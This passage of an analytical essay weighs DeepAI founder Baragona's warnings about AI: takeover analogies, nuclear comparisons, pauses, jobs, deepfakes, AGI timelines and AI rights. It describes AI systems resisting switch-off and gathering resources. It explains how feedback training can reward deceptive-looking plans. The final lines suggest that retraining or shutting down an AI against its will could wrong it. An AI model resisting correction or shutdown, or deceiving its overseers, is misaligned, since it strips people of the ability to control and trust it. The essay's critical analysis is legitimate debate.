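Other people have argued for the premise. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro pointed out that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. An AI with no ill will could then clash with people over land, electricity or the off switch. The history of chimps fits this scenario better than it fits Baragona's war. People mostly harmed chimps by clearing forests for farms and timber and by hunting them for meat, and perhaps 170,000 to 300,000 remain in the wild. People have also set up reserves for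 them. The comparison therefore supports the conclusion that the weaker side's fate depends on what the stronger side wants, which is slightly different from Baragona's conclusion.

Enslavement is the less convincing half of the prediction. An AI better than people at nearly everything would have little use for slaves, except perhaps for manual work until it had good robots.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm's rankings of AI products include DeepAI, denied the missing premise, writing that AI has no goals and won't come alive "any more than your toaster will". Being alive seems irrelevant, since a chess program isn't alive and still picks moves that help it win. His claim about goals is also harder to defend than it was in 2023, because companies now sell AI agents that carry out tasks with many steps and little supervision. A better reply to Baragona is that people design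 AI, whereas chimps had no say in the design of humans. The strength of that reply depends on whether the designers can control what they build.

### The nuclear weapons of software

Baragona's other favourite comparison is between AI and nuclear weapons, and it has two meanings. When he repeated it to The Sun, he explained, "I mean that's how powerful it is". The Daily Mail took it to mean an arms race, although in the interview he went on to discuss the long debate over whether to keep developing nuclear weapons at all.

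As a claim about power, the argument is that anything as destructive as nuclear weapons calls for similar restraint, and that superintelligence would be that destructive. The first premise is hard to dispute, but the second is conjecture. The comparison also fails in an important way, because a warhead does one thing, and only when someone launches it, whereas a superintelligence would be useful for nearly everything and might act by itself. Baragona described AI both as a weapon and as the stronger side in a war with humanity, without choosing between the two. The danger of a weapon lies with its owner, so a responsible owner helps, but one may not make much difference if AI is itself the opponent.

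The arms race is the closer comparison, because rivals in both cases build partly out of fear of each other. But Andres Sawicki, a law professor at the University of Miami, told Fox News in June 2023 that the nuclear race was not the best model for competition over AI, though he thought the United States would benefit from leading.

One difference is that nuclear programmes are easier to track than AI development. They need infrastructure and monitored materials such as uranium, as IFLScience noted when it reported the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google. AI development can be partly tracked too, because training the most powerful models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and the data centres that house them are hard to hide. But the number of chips needed for the same ability falls each year as methods improve, and anyone who steals a finished model can copy it, neither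 of which is true of uranium. AI companies can also sell what they build at every stage, so they have a commercial reason to race that bomb makers lacked.

The nuclear comparison also gives some hope for an international agreement on AI, which Baragona had ruled out. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union both backed a treaty against their spread during the Cold War.

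### Controlling something smarter

Baragona's best argument is that companies are trying to build systems smarter than people, and nobody knows how to control such a system. A system that powerful is dangerous if nobody can control it, whether or not its aims are hostile, so he argues that the companies should stop until someone works out how.

Baragona mostly supported the second step by citing his own helplessness. He told Erie News Now that after more than five years in the industry he felt no better protected than anyone else, and told Fox News that AI was "a tidal wave even for insiders". But he ran a small company that mostly adapted existing models, so his helplessness is weak evidence of what researchers at the largest laboratories can do. He also weakened the point when he told The Sun that people don't fully understand the human brain either, "and we use that every day". That is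 fair, because people often control things they don't understand, as dog trainers do without knowing neuroscience.

A dog trainer, however, can see what the dog did. Part of chatbot training works in a similar way. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the training program adjusts the chatbot to score well with that second model. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a system proposes a plan that nobody can check, the same training rewards plans that merely look good, including deceptive ones. Researchers are trying to address this problem by having AI systems check each other and by studying the calculations inside them, so far with partial success. Baragona didn't discuss this problem, but it is a much stronger reason to accept his second step than anything he said.

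Bill Gates, whom Baragona had put on the other side in 2023, has since come to share the worry. Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) describes a memo in which Gates warned that AI could disrupt white- and blue-collar work, bring new cyber and biological risks, and lead to systems that people struggle to control. Gates also thought AI could become "the greatest equalizer ever invented", depending on what people do now.

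### Jobs and horses

Baragona also expects AI to take jobs faster than society can adapt, because it affects nearly all knowledge work at the same time. He told Digital Nation that programmers, artists, writers and finance workers are "all being affected all at once".

Sawicki gave Fox News the standard reply that digital technology replaced telephone operators and the Industrial Revolution destroyed jobs, but most people would say the change was worth it. This is a fair point, but a telephone operator who lost her job could look for other office work. If AI takes over most office work within a few years, a worker in her position would have far fewer options.

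Baragona's own example was cars replacing horses. The people who worked with horses could retrain, and many blacksmiths became mechanics, but the horses couldn't. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960. The economist Wassily Leontief made the same comparison in the 1980s, suggesting that human labour might lose its importance as horses had. The example supports Baragona only if workers are like the horses, which would require AI to do nearly everything they could retrain for. It is also a poor example of rapid change, because the decline took more than 40 years.

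Baragona's prediction about how quickly AI would spread has held up fairly well. In June 2023 he told The Sun that within five years AI would be part of many people's daily lives, as Google was then. By late 2026, more than a billion people were using AI. But his argument depends on his prediction about jobs, and widespread use of AI doesn't show that people will lose their jobs to it.

### Would a pause have helped?

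Many critics thought a pause was a bad idea even if the danger was real. Scott Opitz, chief technology officer of the automation company ABBYY, called the proposal "laudable" but doubted that a voluntary pause was plausible. In a statement that the Daily Mail printed beside Baragona's interview, Opitz compared a pause to putting toothpaste back in the tube, because AI applications were already everywhere. He was right to doubt that anyone would volunteer, but the letter's proposed pause applied only to training stronger models, not to existing applications.

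A related objection is that China or criminals would carry on regardless. Baragona replied that the same reasoning drove the nuclear race, and that AI can harm the people who make it. The nuclear comparison is weak by itself, because each country in a race may be reasoning correctly even if the result is terrible for all of them. The point about harm to AI's makers is much stronger. Suppose a government rates losing the race at −100, an even chance of winning at 0, and a catastrophe caused by its own AI at −1,000. If it pauses while its rival continues, it gets −100. If it races, it expects −1,000 multiplied by the extra risk of catastrophe. It should race if that risk is below 10% and pause if it is higher. The numbers are invented, but any government that reasons this way has a threshold. Baragona needed to argue that the risk was above it, and he doesn't seem to have offered a figure.

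More than 1,370 people signed a letter denying that there was any such danger, organised by BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT. They said that AI "is not an existential threat to humanity" and would be a force for good "if we get critical decisions about its development and use right" (Taylor, 2023, *A.I. experts downplay ‘nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords’*). That condition weakens the denial considerably, since Baragona feared that people would get those decisions wrong. BCS itself said that a pause was unrealistic and would help bad actors. Its chief executive wanted licensed professionals to build AI, a natural position for a professional body. The pause letter had many more signatures, but neither total is good evidence, because people sign letters they already agree with.

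Other critics thought the subject was a distraction. Kyunghyun Cho, an AI researcher at New York University, complained that talk of extinction was "sucking the air out of the room". An essay in the magazine Noema argued more mildly that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is possible but unlikely, and that public debate should concentrate on real problems. A 2025 essay from Brookings, a Washington research institute, argued that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks but still need to understand the existential one.

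Baragona could accept most of this, since he talked about face search, deepfakes and jobs as readily as about extinction. Calling extinction "unlikely" isn't very reassuring, because even a 5% chance would justify a lot of precaution.

### Deepfakes and Washington

Baragona's firmest policy position was that deepfakes should be illegal. He told The Sun that there was "no good reason" for cloning people's voices and faces. He told Digital Nation that deepfakes should not exist at all and that governments should treat using one to deceive as a major crime.

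A ban on using deepfakes to deceive people is easy to defend, but a ban on the technology would also prohibit good uses. People with motor neurone disease, for example, can record their voices before they lose them, so that a speech device can later sound like them. Britain chose a much narrower approach. Demony (2025), in *Britain to make sexually explicit 'deepfakes' a crime*, reported the government's plan to criminalise creating and sharing sexually explicit deepfakes.

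He also thought AI needed more oversight, and told Fox News in June 2023 that regulation could help, though he doubted that policymakers were capable of it. He complained to Digital Nation that the two American parties couldn't work together on anything meaningful, let alone something as complex as AI.

Two weeks after interviewing Baragona, Fox News covered a proposal for a federal AI agency, which senators from both parties supported and Senator Michael Bennet had put into a bill. Sawicki, the expert who opposed the agency in that article, wanted to handle copyright, patents and other concrete problems one at a time. The article's only sentence on Baragona repeated his doubts about the government and about how well insiders were prepared, but didn't include his opinion of the agency. His preference for punishing specific harms suggests he would have sided with Sawicki, but that is a guess.

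### "Someone should stop the AI industry"

Baragona said this to Creative Bloq while running an AI company that he called his only livelihood. The obvious criticism is that he wanted others to stop so that he could continue.

The best defence, as with the pause letter, is that the danger he feared lies in training ever more powerful models, which DeepAI didn't do. DeepAI may add slightly to the demand for better models, but closing it in 2023 would hardly have affected the large laboratories. He could also say that one company's sacrifice achieves little without a rule that binds every company, and that a person can likewise support higher taxes without sending the government extra money.

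This answers the charge about superintelligence, but it doesn't address his worry that people will no longer be able to tell what is real online. His own product adds to that harm, if only a little. In the same interview he said that photorealism was users' most common request and that DeepAI would "probably increase the photorealism gradually over time". He then called the loss of trust "really troubling" and admitted that he didn't know what the company or the world should do about it.

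His complaint to The Sun that people build deepfakes only because it's possible and fun has a similar problem, because he had defended AI art to Creative Bloq as a cool technology that's "fun to play with".

His warnings also brought his tiny company, DeepAI, a lot of free publicity, and a pause might have helped it catch up with richer rivals. None of this shows that he was insincere, and his readiness to say awkward things about his own industry suggests that he meant it. But these benefits make his signature weaker evidence of danger than a warning from someone with more to lose.

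### Five to ten years

In July 2023 Baragona guessed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work that people can, would arrive in five to ten years, between 2028 and 2033. That was an early estimate for the time. In a large survey of AI researchers that autumn, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047.

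Some well-placed people now expect it sooner than he did. Digg reported in November 2026 that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65% (*Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*). Legg uses the term for an AI that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can.

Others expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in April and May when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters,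 who are people with excellent records of prediction.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as superintelligence, since matching an ordinary person is far easier than beating the top tenth of people in every profession. Baragona's range of dates looks reasonable for the easier standard but early for the harder one.

### Cures, and AI with rights

Baragona also expects large benefits in medicine, transport and science. He told The Sun that AI could help diagnose rare diseases and find cures, and that he had seen demonstrations in which "it already works". A demonstration is much weaker evidence than a clinical trial. He told Digital Nation that the economic boom would be at least as big as the one from the internet or smartphones.

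These hopes fit his warnings fairly well if specialised tools can deliver most of the benefits. A program that recognises a rare disease in a scan doesn't need to be superintelligent. But if the most valuable cures and discoveries depend on much more capable general systems, a long pause would delay them, and some patients would die waiting. He doesn't seem to have weighed that harm.

By 2024 he was also asking what people might owe to AI. He told HostingAdvice that AI personalities would quickly become part of society, and that people would have to face old science fiction questions: "Do they have souls? Should they have rights?" The prospect of a natural-sounding computer "with full emotional depth" prompted these questions, which he did not answer. But a machine can sound emotional without feeling anything, just as the "drunk friend" among DeepAI's own chatbots in 2023 could sound drunk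 without being drunk.

The question also complicates his argument about control. If an AI had feelings and a claim to rights, switching it off or retraining it against its will could wrong it, even if that were the safest choice.
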